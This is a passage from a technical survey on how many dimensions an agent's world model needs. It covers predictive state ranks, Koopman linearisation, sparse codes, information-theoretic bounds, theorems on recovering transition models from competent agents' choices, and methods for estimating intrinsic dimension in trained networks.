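For predictive states, Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, derive the count from a table they call the system-dynamics matrix. It has a row for every possible history and a column for every test, and each entry is the probability that the test succeeds after that history:

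Dᵢⱼ = P(tⱼ | hᵢ).

The matrix is infinite, but its rank, the number of linearly independent columns, may be finite. If the rank is r, then r well-chosen tests are enough to compute every other prediction as a weighted sum, and no smaller set is. For a POMDP with n states, the rank is at most n, the same bound that Littman and colleagues give. Allowing a constant in the weighted sums removes one coordinate and lowers the bound to n − 1, the number of dimensions of the belief.

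The rank can be much smaller than the number of hidden states. The unobserved parcel in the corridor doubles the number of hidden states but leaves the rank unchanged, since no test depends on it. Singh and colleagues also cite a rank-three system, devised by Herbert Jaeger, that no POMDP with finitely many states can reproduce. The rank depends only on observable behaviour, while the number of hidden states depends on how the system is described.

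A linear state can need far more dimensions than a nonlinear one, though. Float-reset, the five-position example, needs five linear predictions but only two nonlinear ones. The gap is larger for a register that holds k bits in a ring and shows only the leftmost, where the agent can rotate the ring either way or flip the visible bit. A linear predictive state needs 2ᵏ tests and a nonlinear one only k + 1. For 20 bits, that is 1,048,576 against 21. A network that can compute nonlinear functions doesn't need the extra dimensions, so the linear count is a poor guide to the minimum width. It matters mainly to researchers who use linear probes. Training can sometimes produce codes that suit these probes, as *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves for one training method and a broad class of worlds.

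### Linear dynamics

One can also require that the latent state change linearly from step to step, which would make prediction and control much easier. The theory of this goes back to Bernard Koopman. If the state changes by the rule x → f(x), the Koopman operator K turns any function g of the state into the function that gives g's value one step later:

(Kg)(x) = g(f(x)).

K is linear even when f is not, because the next value of g + h is always the next value of g plus the next value of h. But K acts on the space of all functions of the state, which has infinitely many dimensions. A finite linear model requires a finite set of functions whose next values are weighted sums of their current values.

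Adding one coordinate is sometimes enough to make a nonlinear system linear. Suppose that at each step x becomes 0.9x and y becomes 0.5y + x². If w = x² is added as a third coordinate, w becomes 0.81w and all three update linearly. If x instead becomes 0.9x − 0.1x², the next value of x² includes x³ and x⁴, and their next values include still higher powers, so there are always more powers to add as coordinates.

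*Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* (Liu, Ozay and Sontag, 2023) gives a less obvious example of a code that makes nonlinear motion linear. A point in the plane spirals onto a circle of radius one, which no linear system in the plane can do. If r is the point's distance from the centre, the code (x/r, y/r, 1/r² − 1) makes the motion exactly linear everywhere except at the centre. The first two coordinates rotate steadily and the third decays to zero.

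Liu and colleagues' main result is that if a system can settle into several separate end states, then under mild conditions no continuous code with linear dynamics and finitely many coordinates can keep those end states apart. For example, a point on a line might move toward 1 if it starts right of 0, move toward −1 if it starts left of 0, and stay put if it starts at 0. When a linear system converges, its end point is a continuous function of its starting point. Starting points just right of 0 all end at the code for 1, while 0 itself ends at the code for 0. By continuity, these two codes must be equal, and by the same argument the code for −1 must equal them too. Liu and colleagues also show that approximate linear codes fitted to data tend toward the same collapse as the samples become more numerous and more closely spaced, so more data would not fix the problem.

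Giving up continuity does help. A function that is 1 for every starting point left of 0 and 0 elsewhere never changes along a path, so its dynamics are trivially linear. Ruiz-Morales, Vanoost and colleagues (2025), in *Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series*, use functions of this kind to explain why joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) tend to cluster time series by the rule that generated them. JEPAs are networks that learn by predicting the encoding of missing or future data instead of the data themselves. The paper proves that an idealised version of the training objective reaches its optimum when the encoder's output identifies which regime the system is in. In tests on synthetic data, learning such an encoder depended on keeping the linear predictor close to the identity, which leaves its input unchanged.

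Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *LpWM*, take the discontinuous approach to its limit. They divide the whole state space into N cells and use a one-hot code, a vector of N coordinates in which the current cell's coordinate is 1 and the rest are 0. Each action a has a matrix P(a) of zeros and ones that moves the 1 to the next cell:

zₜ₊₁ = P(aₜ) zₜ.

This is exactly linear in z, but only approximately right about the world, since the code rounds every state to the centre of its cell. Suppose that rounding moves a state by at most ε, and that one step of the true dynamics can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most L. The initial rounding then causes an error of at most Lε after the step, and rounding the result adds another ε, for a total of (L + 1)ε. Over H steps the bound is

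ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ).

For ten steps, this comes to 11ε if L = 1 and 2,047ε if L = 2.

Adding cells reduces ε slowly. In a d-dimensional cube, ε is proportional to N^(−1/d), so halving the error for the five-dimensional block-pushing scenes takes 32 times as many coordinates. One-hot codes for any two different cells are also equally far apart, so a planner could not use the distance to a goal's code as a guide.

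A representation that uses the structure of the world can need far fewer dimensions than one that divides the world into cells. If each action turns the two joints of the robot arm by chosen angles, the sines and cosines of the joint angles give four coordinates that update exactly and linearly, with one rotation matrix per joint. A one-hot code with one-degree cells needs 360² = 129,600 coordinates to represent the same motion approximately.

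### Sparse codes in practice

Nobody trains one-hot codes of that size, so Kuang and colleagues tested sparse codes, in which many coordinates are exactly zero, as a compromise. They trained a model much like that of Maes and colleagues but pushed its codes toward sparsity. Between 28% and 63% of the coordinates were still active, far more than the single active coordinate of a one-hot code. They compared this model with the original dense one at widths from 384 to 4,096 and with six kinds of predictor, from a single linear map to a six-layer transformer.

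In a simple environment called Wall, the linear map was enough for nearly perfect planning with either kind of code. On the block-pushing task it failed with both. The six-layer transformer worked about equally well with both. Sparse codes made a large difference only between these extremes:

| Predictor on the block-pushing task | Advantage of sparse codes in planning success |
| --- | --- |
| Linear map from one frame | none (both fail) |
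| Linear map from three frames | 11 to 23 percentage points |
| Linear map from three frames, then one nonlinear layer | 24 to 57 points |
| The same, with matrices that depend on the latent state | 36 to 45 points |
| Transformer with one or six layers | little or none |

The failure of the linear map does not contradict the one-hot theorem. Even 4,096 one-hot cells would divide each of the task's five coordinates into only about five intervals, which is much too coarse for pushing a block. The theorem also allows a different matrix for every action, while the linear predictor only adds a term for the action. The experiment does support a trade-off in which a simpler predictor can be enough if the code is easier to predict. At a width of 384, the predictor with one nonlinear layer has 0.74 million parameters, compared with 25.8 million for the six-layer transformer.

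The sparse codes also had some of the structure expected from the theory of regimes. In a two-dimensional world with four zones, each with its own force field, the set of active coordinates identified the zone almost perfectly, even when nothing in the image marked the zones. The magnitudes of the active coordinates were better indicators of the agent's position within a zone. With randomly chosen goals, planning with the sparse codes succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the dense model.

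This did not carry over automatically to a robot arm that moves a cube. There, changes in the set of active coordinates correlated strongly with the arm's motion (0.87) but hardly at all with whether the gripper touched the cube (0.05). An extra training term that discouraged rapid changes raised the correlation with contact to 0.61, so sparsity alone doesn't determine which regimes a code will separate. Separating the physically meaningful regimes better did not change planning success here.

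### Counting bits

Measuring information in bits avoids the question of how to arrange coordinates, but it requires choosing a precision. Locating an object in a one-metre square to the nearest centimetre means choosing among 100 × 100 = 10,000 cells, which takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits if all cells are equally likely. If some cells are more likely than others, a good code needs fewer bits on average, and the minimum average is essentially the entropy, H.

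Dimension reappears in how fast the number of bits grows. Going from centimetres to millimetres adds 6.6 bits, twice the 3.3 bits that a tenfold refinement costs for one coordinate. The Rényi information dimension, which *Achieving the Fundamental Limit of Lossless Analog Compression via Polarization* (2023) uses, is the limit of this ratio:

d(X) = lim H(X rounded to steps of 1/n) / log n, as n grows.

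The information dimension is 2 for the object in the square, but it can also be a fraction. A gripper that is fully closed half the time, and otherwise open by a continuously varying amount, has information dimension 0.5, because measuring it more finely gives new information only half the time.

Rate-distortion theory replaces the fixed grid with an allowed average error. The rate R(D) is the smallest amount of information about X that a reconstruction X̂ can carry while keeping the average error within D:

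R(D) = min I(X; X̂), subject to E[error(X, X̂)] ≤ D.

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that one variable contains about another. If a coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the allowed root-mean-square error is δ, the rate is log₂(σ/δ) bits, or zero if σ is no larger than δ. With an allowed error of 1 cm, a position with a standard deviation of 10 cm takes about 3.3 bits, and a vibration with a standard deviation of half a centimetre takes none.

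The information a model must encode depends on how error is measured. Under average pixel error, a small ball in a camera image needs very few bits, since leaving it out changes few pixels. If the task is to catch the ball, its position may matter more than the rest of the image combined. Rate-distortion theory gives the number of bits needed to meet a given error standard, but the standard must be based on the questions the model has to answer.

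The supplement to *Planning in 8 Tokens*, a paper on a compact image encoder called CompACT, applies this idea to planning. It calls a latent state z of an observation o planning-sufficient if z carries as much information as o about the optimal action a*:

I(z; a*) = I(o; a*).

If every observation has a single optimal action, the smallest possible entropy of such a latent state is H(a*). A latent state cannot carry more information about the action than its own entropy, so H(z) is at least I(z; a*), which here equals H(a*). The encoder can reach this bound by outputting the optimal action.

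That last step shows a weakness in the definition, because an encoder that outputs the action is a policy and leaves a planner nothing to do. The definition also leaves out the goal. In the ten-cell corridor, the best move toward any one target is left, right or stay, which takes at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits to encode. But if the encoder runs before someone names the target, the latent state has to distinguish all ten cells, which takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits when they are equally likely. For a world model that must serve many goals, the entropy of a single action is therefore only a lower bound, and may be far below the information it needs.

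CompACT stores each image as 8 to 16 tokens. Each token is one of 64,000 possible codes, or about 16 bits, so an image takes about 128 to 256 bits. CompACT argues in its supplement that this is comfortably above the bound because robots' actions have only three to five degrees of freedom. The number of bits needed also depends on precision, but the conclusion is reasonable for the navigation task, where the planner chooses only three numbers. Specifying all three to one part in a thousand takes about 30 bits. The tokens must meet the bound to support planning, but the bound is so low that meeting it is weak evidence that they do.

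For the arm with two freely turning joints, the different ways of counting give values from 1 to 129,600:

| What is counted | Assumptions | Value for two freely turning joints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinates of an arbitrary code | Unlimited precision, no continuity | 1 |
| Intrinsic dimension | Small, smooth variations around a position | 2 |
| Coordinates of a continuous code | Different positions get different codes | 3 |
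| Whitney's bound | Holds for any smooth two-dimensional manifold | 4 |
| Coordinates of a linear code | Weighted sums recover both sines and both cosines | 4 |
| Coordinates with exactly linear dynamics | Each action turns the joints by set angles, with its own matrix | 4 |
| Successive readings of one sensor | Fixed motion, typical sensor, no noise | 5 for every position, 3 for almost every position |
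| Numbers in a belief | One-degree cells, any probabilities allowed | 129,599 |
| Coordinates of a one-hot code | One-degree cells, approximate linear dynamics | 129,600 |
| Bits for the position | One-degree cells, all equally likely | about 17.0 |
| Bits for the best action | One fixed goal; each joint turns one way, the other way or not at all | at most 3.2 |

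## Theory: what competent behaviour proves about an agent's internal model

The theory so far assumes that an agent has a world model and asks what the model must contain. But an agent might manage without one. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. On this view, an agent that can look again at any moment has little need for a stored description, and intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action. Richens and colleagues, who argue against this view, acknowledge that agents trained without an explicit world model now handle a wide range of tasks. The corridor agent that only has to reach the right-hand end is a simple example that supports Brooks, since it can move right whatever it observes. But Brooks was attacking the explicit representations that engineers built into early AI systems.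 As Harwood, Faustino and Altair note in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), this leaves open whether successful agents contain an implicit model that nobody designed.

As Richens and colleagues explain, the Good Regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) is much weaker than its slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Conant and Ashby proved that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must choose its actions deterministically. They then count the rule that assigns an action to each state as a model of the system, even if it assigns the same action to every state. "Always move right" would therefore count as a model of the corridor, because it guarantees that the corridor agent ends up in cell 10.

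### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues get a stronger result by assuming that the agent can achieve many different goals. Their environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent observes the full state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. Its policy is deterministic and takes the goal and the history as inputs.

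The goals consist of conditions on states and actions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n conditions has depth n. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as either repairing a machine, or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

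Suppose an outsider wants to know P, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The outsider gives the agent a goal that requires it to return to s and take action a there N times. If the agent starts with action a, it succeeds when at most k of the N attempts lead to s′. If it starts with some other action b, it succeeds when more than k do. The agent can't influence how the attempts turn out, so its first action is a bet on whether more than k of them will lead to s′.

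That number follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. As the outsider raises k, a competent agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" close to the median, which is within one of N · P. Dividing the switching point by N gives an estimate of P. For P = 0.5 and 50 attempts, the chances near the switching point are:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Bet of an agent with δ = 0.1 |
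| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 | 0.336 | 0.664 | more than k |
| 24 | 0.444 | 0.556 | more than k |
| 25 | 0.556 | 0.444 | at most k |
| 26 | 0.664 | 0.336 | at most k |

At k = 24 the agent needs a chance of at least 0.9 × 0.556 ≈ 0.50, so it cannot take the bet with a chance of 0.444. It must switch at exactly k = 25, and the estimate is 25/50 = 0.5.

The general guarantee has to cover every P and δ. N attempts require a goal of depth n = 2N + 1, because each attempt adds two conditions and the opening action adds one. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ then satisfies

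|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. The table shows that the guarantee can be quite loose.

The ability to handle deeper goals can make up for a lower success rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9) reveals P just as accurately if it can handle goals of depth 901. The guarantee is weaker for rare transitions. With P = 0.01 and the original δ and n, the error can reach 0.015, which is larger than P itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with a limited horizon does not need to learn about rare transitions.

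The guarantee does not hold for a myopic agent, one whose goals all concern only the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead to the goal, but not how likely. If all actions had the same effect, every choice would be optimal regardless of the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that no procedure can bound any transition probability from a myopic agent's choices.

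They also tested a simplified version of the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the mean error fell from 0.066 with goals up to depth 10 to 0.031 with goals up to depth 300. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, probably because most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, but the extraction still worked well on average.

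However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each one learned explicit transition probabilities from its data and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model the agent already has. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one.

### Random policies and hidden states

Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random, which could hide what they know. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to such agents if δ is below one half. The limit comes from the either-or questions, since an agent that answers all of them by tossing a coin always gets at least half the best possible chance. With L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the bound for N attempts becomes

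|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, this comes to about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes also proves that the result holds when the agent can't observe the full state, even in worlds where every state looks the same. This is because the goals still refer to the true states. An agent that moves at random will eventually take action a in state s often enough, and since the goals have no deadline, moving at random is as good as any other strategy. The only decision that matters is the opening bet, which requires the agent to know P, though it may never find out that it has achieved the goal.

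Cifuentes acknowledges that much depends on this. A penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals referred to observations instead of true states, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probability. Goals about observations are closer to how people train and test real agents, so the extension is less relevant to those agents than it first appears.

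Cifuentes also reduces the number of alternatives in each goal. With 50 attempts, each of Richens and colleagues' goals combines about 10¹⁵ sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes's goals offer only two, r successes in a row or m failures in a row, and an optimal agent chooses the more likely one. For example, if the probability of success, P, is 0.3, the agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.343) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.240). These two choices show that P lies between 0.276 and 0.318. The error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original guarantee.

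Simpler goals have a drawback too, because the proof uses long runs that are very unlikely to occur. With P = 0.3, for example, a run of 50 failures has a probability of about 2 in 100 million. The agent's failure rate is measured relative to the best possible chance of success, so it must choose well even between two options that will both almost certainly fail. Ordinary training gives an agent little reason to learn to do this. In the goals of Richens and colleagues, the better option always has at least a one-half chance of success.

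### Average performance and memory

A guarantee for every goal is a lot to ask of any real agent. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only a low average regret, where regret is the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. The agent may also act at random. In a bet between an event and its opposite, let m be the distance of the event's probability from one half, and w the probability that the agent picks the worse side. Then

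regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the event has a probability of 0.8, m is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w. An average regret of 0.05 on such bets means the agent picks the wrong side at most 6.7% of the time. If the event has a probability of 0.51, a wrong choice adds almost no regret, so we can infer little from regret about what the agent knows.

For the either-or goals, this gives a bound on the average error over all transitions. Part of the bound shrinks as the number of attempts grows, but another part is proportional to the average regret and remains however many attempts there are. The bound's usefulness depends on the size of the environment. The corridor with the cycling screen has 160 × 3 × 160 = 76,800 combinations of state, action and next state, of which only one in 160 is possible. An agent that always bets on "at most k" and then moves at random is right about every impossible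 transition, so its average regret is only about 0.6%, even though it knows nothing about the corridor. The bound holds for this agent only because an estimate of zero for every transition also has an average error of about 0.6%. The Good Regulator theorem has the same weakness, since it also lets a constant policy count as knowledge. For worlds with hidden states, Nayebi rules this out by requiring that enough of the bets have a clear answer each way.

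Where Cifuentes relies on true states, Nayebi's treatment of hidden states uses bets about future observations after a given series of actions, like the tests in a predictive state representation. Suppose a robot has watched someone put a key in either the left or the right drawer, and both drawers are now closed. The current image is the same either way, but the chance of seeing the key after opening the left drawer is 0.9 if the key went into the left drawer and 0.1 if it went into the right. If the robot's memory merges the two histories, the robot must bet the same way after both, and its average regret over the pair is at least 0.44. An agent with lower average regret on such pairs must keep the two histories distinct in memory. Nayebi thus derives a version of the merging rule for latent states from performance alone.

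A simple bet shows only whether an agent thinks an event's probability is above or below one half, so an agent that bets the key is in the left drawer may give it a chance of 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi estimates the probability by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 2 × (average regret) + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and an agent without regret, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05.

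The outsider can recover the effects of actions, provided that choosing an action in the model corresponds to intervening in the world. The outsider can't recover counterfactuals, which are what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. Nayebi's proof compares two machines, each with a hidden coin toss, two buttons and a lamp. In machine A, the lamp lights on heads whichever button the agent presses. In machine B, the first button lights the lamp only on heads, and the second only on tails. Either button therefore lights the lamp half the time in both machines. But if the agent presses the first button and the lamp lights, the coin must have landed heads, so the second button would also have lit the lamp in machine A but not in machine B.

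Richens and colleagues also point out that transition probabilities generally do not determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent can achieve every goal in its environment without knowing which causes which, but it may need to know if the environment changes.

### Competence at only some tasks

Most agents are good at only some things, and several papers work out how much of a model this implies. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, restrict the theorem to affordances, which are actions that achieve their intended result in a given state. Picking up a block is an affordance when the gripper is next to it but not when the gripper is across the room. They prove that a deterministic agent that reliably achieves deep goals using these actions encodes a partial world model, which covers their effects and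 may be wrong about everything else. If regret stays below ζ on almost all tasks, the typical error is

½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))),

or about 0.055 for ζ = 0.1 and n = 100.

They also used a language model to predict the results of actions in a simulated block-moving task. A search over every action found no reward within its budget of four simulations. When the language model first narrowed the choice to actions that seemed possible, the search needed 2.75 simulations on average. This experiment, with four random seeds per method, suggests that partial models are useful for planning. It is not evidence for the theorem, because they did not extract the model from an agent's policy.

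*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent performs badly on some set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy would perform well on them. Someone who sees only the policy can't tell the false model from the true one. The paper therefore certifies transitions locally, where the agent is close to optimal. These transitions are often bottlenecks that many routes pass through.

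Harwood and colleagues consider the narrowest case, an agent that is optimal for a single reward function. They prove that its policy carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. The proof assumes a uniform distribution over all transition probabilities. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, and swapping the effects of actions can make a different policy optimal. Each of the mⁿ deterministic policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ.

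For an environment the size of the cycling corridor, this is 160 × log₂ 3 ≈ 254 bits, although a full description needs 76,320 probabilities. The result also covers an agent that maximises only its next reward, provided it may start in any state. This is consistent with the theorem about myopic agents, because learning that right is better than left in some state gives information about the two actions together but does not bound any single probability.

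These 254 bits are not a minimum size for the latent state. An agent that always moves right needs only one latent state, but someone who knew nothing about the environment would learn from its policy that right is the best action in all 160 states. The information is in the rule the agent follows, so the latent state doesn't have to hold it. The figure also depends on treating an action's effects in different states as unrelated. If the same person already knew that one action was best everywhere, and thought each of the three was equally likely to be that action, the policy would give them only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits.

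### The form of the recovered model

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Their assumptions imply that such an agent must contain the information in a world model, but not that it has a separate component that predicts the next state. With 50 attempts per goal, extracting all the transitions of the cycling corridor could take 3.84 million questions, and the agent may work out each answer separately. Brooks could accept the theorem and still maintain that nobody needs to build a model into an agent.

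Richens and colleagues concede that the theorem does not show whether the agent uses the model, for example to plan. They add that the policy is a function of the network's activations, so the activations must encode the model too. This is true of the activations for all goals taken together, but while the agent is pursuing one goal, its activations need to contain only what that goal requires. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses this gap by removing the label that tells the agent which task it faces. The agent then sees only its own history, so whatever it knows about the world has to be in its memory.

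The extraction can also miss knowledge. If an agent has an accurate model but plans badly with it, its choices reveal little about the model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that probes might succeed where their method fails.

None of the bounds depends on the width of the latent state, and Harwood and colleagues state that they make no claim about the form of a model. The closest result to such a claim is Nayebi's proof that two agents must group histories in the same way if their regret approaches zero on the same bets and neither memory keeps unnecessary distinctions. Their memories are then the same up to an invertible recoding, which can change the number of coordinates, as with the three- and four-coordinate codes for the two-jointed arm. The theorem therefore determines which histories the memory distinguishes, but not its dimension.

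What the theorems prove also depends on which differences between states the goals mention. The goals used by Richens and colleagues can name any state in full, so an agent competent at all of them must tell every state apart. Nayebi notes that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals". If every goal in the corridor names only a cell, an outsider can recover how the agent moves among the ten cells, but nothing about the order of the sixteen pictures.

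## Measuring how many dimensions a trained model uses

The theorems about competent behaviour do not determine the number of dimensions, so researchers measure it in trained networks. They run a network on many observations, record the latent state for each, and analyse the resulting cloud of points. The several available estimators measure different things, so their estimates for the same cloud can differ severalfold.

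### Counting directions by their variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the latent states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The variances along these directions, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and together they form its spectrum. The simplest measure is the number of components that it takes to reach a chosen share of the total variance, often 95%. The participation ratio avoids choosing a threshold:

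PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly k. The effective rank is also k in this case. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalue shares pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ, or exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Suppose a latent state varies in twelve directions, two with an eigenvalue of 5 and ten with an eigenvalue of 0.1. The total variance is 11, so the participation ratio is 121/50.1, or about 2.4. The two large directions hold about 91% of the variance. Reaching 95%, a variance of 10.45, requires five of the small directions as well.

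| Measure | Value for this spectrum |
| --- | --- |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 2.4 |
| Effective rank | 3.1 |
| Components for 95% of the variance | 7 |
| Components for 99% of the variance | 11 |
| Directions with any variance | 12 |

Small eigenvalues have little effect on the participation ratio because it squares them, whereas a 95% variance threshold counts every component needed to reach 95%. A number of dimensions from PCA therefore means little without the measure and threshold used to calculate it.

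### Curved sets and nearest neighbours

All of these measures count linear directions, so they can give a number much larger than the intrinsic dimension if the latent states lie on a curved set. For points spread evenly around a circle, the covariance matrix has two equal eigenvalues, so the participation ratio is 2, although the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1. If the data cover only a quarter of the circle, one principal component accounts for 96% of the variance.

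The gap can be much larger. Consider the code

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 96θ, sin 96θ).

A single closed curve in a 192-dimensional space can have equal variance in every direction, so its participation ratio is 192 even though the curve is one-dimensional. An encoder can similarly spread a scene with five degrees of freedom over 192 directions by bending the set of latent states.

Nearest-neighbour estimators get around this by using only short distances, over which a smooth curve is almost straight. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) introduced TwoNN, which uses just two distances per point, r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest. The method computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ for each point, as described in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026).

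The distribution of μ reveals the dimension. If points are equally dense throughout a small d-dimensional region, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/x of the centre is the smaller ball's share of the volume, so

P(μ > x) = x⁻ᵈ.

The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half the points on a line, a quarter of those on a plane, and one in 32 in five dimensions. The average of ln μ is 1/d, so the estimate from N points is

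d = N / Σ ln μᵢ.

The method's main assumption, stated in *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026), is that the density is constant out to the second neighbour. Using only two neighbours makes this more plausible but also makes the estimate sensitive to noise. A slightly noisy circle looks two-dimensional at distances smaller than the noise and one-dimensional at somewhat larger ones. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it more robust to noise and shows how the estimate changes with scale. When data are sparse, even the nearest neighbours can be too far apart. The fastest wave in the 192-coordinate curve repeats every 3.75 degrees, so an estimator needs samples much closer together than that to detect a curve.

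### Counting state variables from video

Chen, Huang and colleagues at Columbia University made an early attempt to count a system's variables in this way in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021). They trained a network to predict the next two video frames from the current two, since a single frame does not show velocity. The network's latent vectors had far more dimensions than the number of variables they expected. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of these vectors with the Levina-Bickel method, which resembles TwoNN but uses more neighbours. They then trained a second network to compress the vectors to the estimated number of dimensions.

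Chen and colleagues' best-known test was a double pendulum, two rigid arms joined end to end. Its state has four variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. They reported an estimate of 4.71, and four other estimators gave between 3.33 and 5.00. For an elastic double pendulum, which has six variables, the Levina-Bickel estimate was 5.34. They rounded to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, which gave the correct values, four and six. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have given five for both, so the method relied partly on knowledge of mechanics.

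The estimates also depend on how the network was trained. *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition* (Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson, 2024) repeated the measurements with 64-number latent states and a different estimator. Chen and colleagues' network gave 3.52 for the rigid pendulum and 4.46 for the elastic one. With a training penalty on abrupt changes over time, the estimates were 4.02 and 6.00. The method is least certain for unfamiliar systems, where it would be most useful. For a video of flames, whose true number is unknown, Columbia Engineering (2022) announced 24 variables, while the repeated measurements gave 10.4 without the penalty and 8.0 with it.

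The number of variables does not determine which variables a model learns. Columbia Engineering reported that each restart gave the same number of variables, but the variables themselves differed. In the double pendulum, two of the four loosely matched the arms' angles, and the other two matched nothing the team tried. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) found that such variables form a highly disorganised state space unless training constrains them. For a single pendulum, Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty produced a ring in which direction represents the angle and distance from the centre represents the angular velocity. A continuous code with two coordinates was therefore possible, so the jumps in the earlier code came from training, not topology.

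Chen and colleagues also tried narrowing the first network's latent vector, but its predictions broke down well before the vector was as small as the true number of variables. A network may therefore be hard to train directly at a width that is sufficient in principle. Once they had obtained the narrow code of four variables, it helped with long rollouts. Predictions that passed through this code at every step continued to look like a pendulum, while those that used only the wider vectors became blurred or lost the pendulum. The narrow code was less accurate for a single step, so their final method used the wide vectors for several steps and then the narrow code for one.

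### Restricting what a probe can read

Another approach is to count the directions a probe needs. Researchers keep the top k principal components of the latent state, train a new probe on those alone, and raise k until the probe does nearly as well as one trained on the full state. This measures dimension relative to the quantity the probe predicts, unlike the spectrum.

*State of Mind* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many dimensions a world model of brain activity uses. The model receives three minutes of brain scans from someone watching a film, together with features of the film, and predicts the activity of 1,000 brain regions over the next minute. A linear probe on all 2,048 coordinates of the model's latent state explained 16.0% of the variance in future activity. It also explained 5.5% of the difference between two viewings of the same film by the same person, a difference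 that no model could predict from the film alone.

Twelve components were enough for half of each score, and 48 were enough for 80%. Reaching 90% took 96 components for future activity and 128 for the difference between viewings. The leading components were more informative than randomly chosen directions. The first 32 explained 4.0% of the difference between viewings, compared with 1.5% for a random 32-dimensional subspace.

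About 100 of the 2,048 dimensions carry 90% of what the probe can extract. This number is better read as an upper limit than as the model's true dimension, because PCA ranks directions by variance, not usefulness to the probe, and a better choice of directions might need fewer. The result also describes the model more than the brain, since most of the variance in brain activity was unexplained. Retraining the model at half the width lowered both scores by only 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that much of the original width was unnecessary.

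Pariente, Boero and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear World Models*, found a much lower number in models for control. They used the same 192-coordinate encoder design as Maes and colleagues but replaced the flexible predictor with a simpler rule,

zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ + M(zₜ) aₜ,

where M(z) is a matrix that depends on the latent state, computed from B + Cz and then normalised. Training also requires that the action be recoverable from two successive latent states. In four environments, most of the variance lay in about as many principal components as the action has dimensions. In TwoRoom, where a dot moves between two rooms, the first two components closely tracked its horizontal and vertical position. In the other environments, the leading components traced circles that represented angles.

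Pariente and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the latent states are organised around what the agent can control. The training objective may contribute, because recovering the action requires each action dimension to move the latent state in its own direction. They also caution that PCA alone does not establish the intrinsic dimension.

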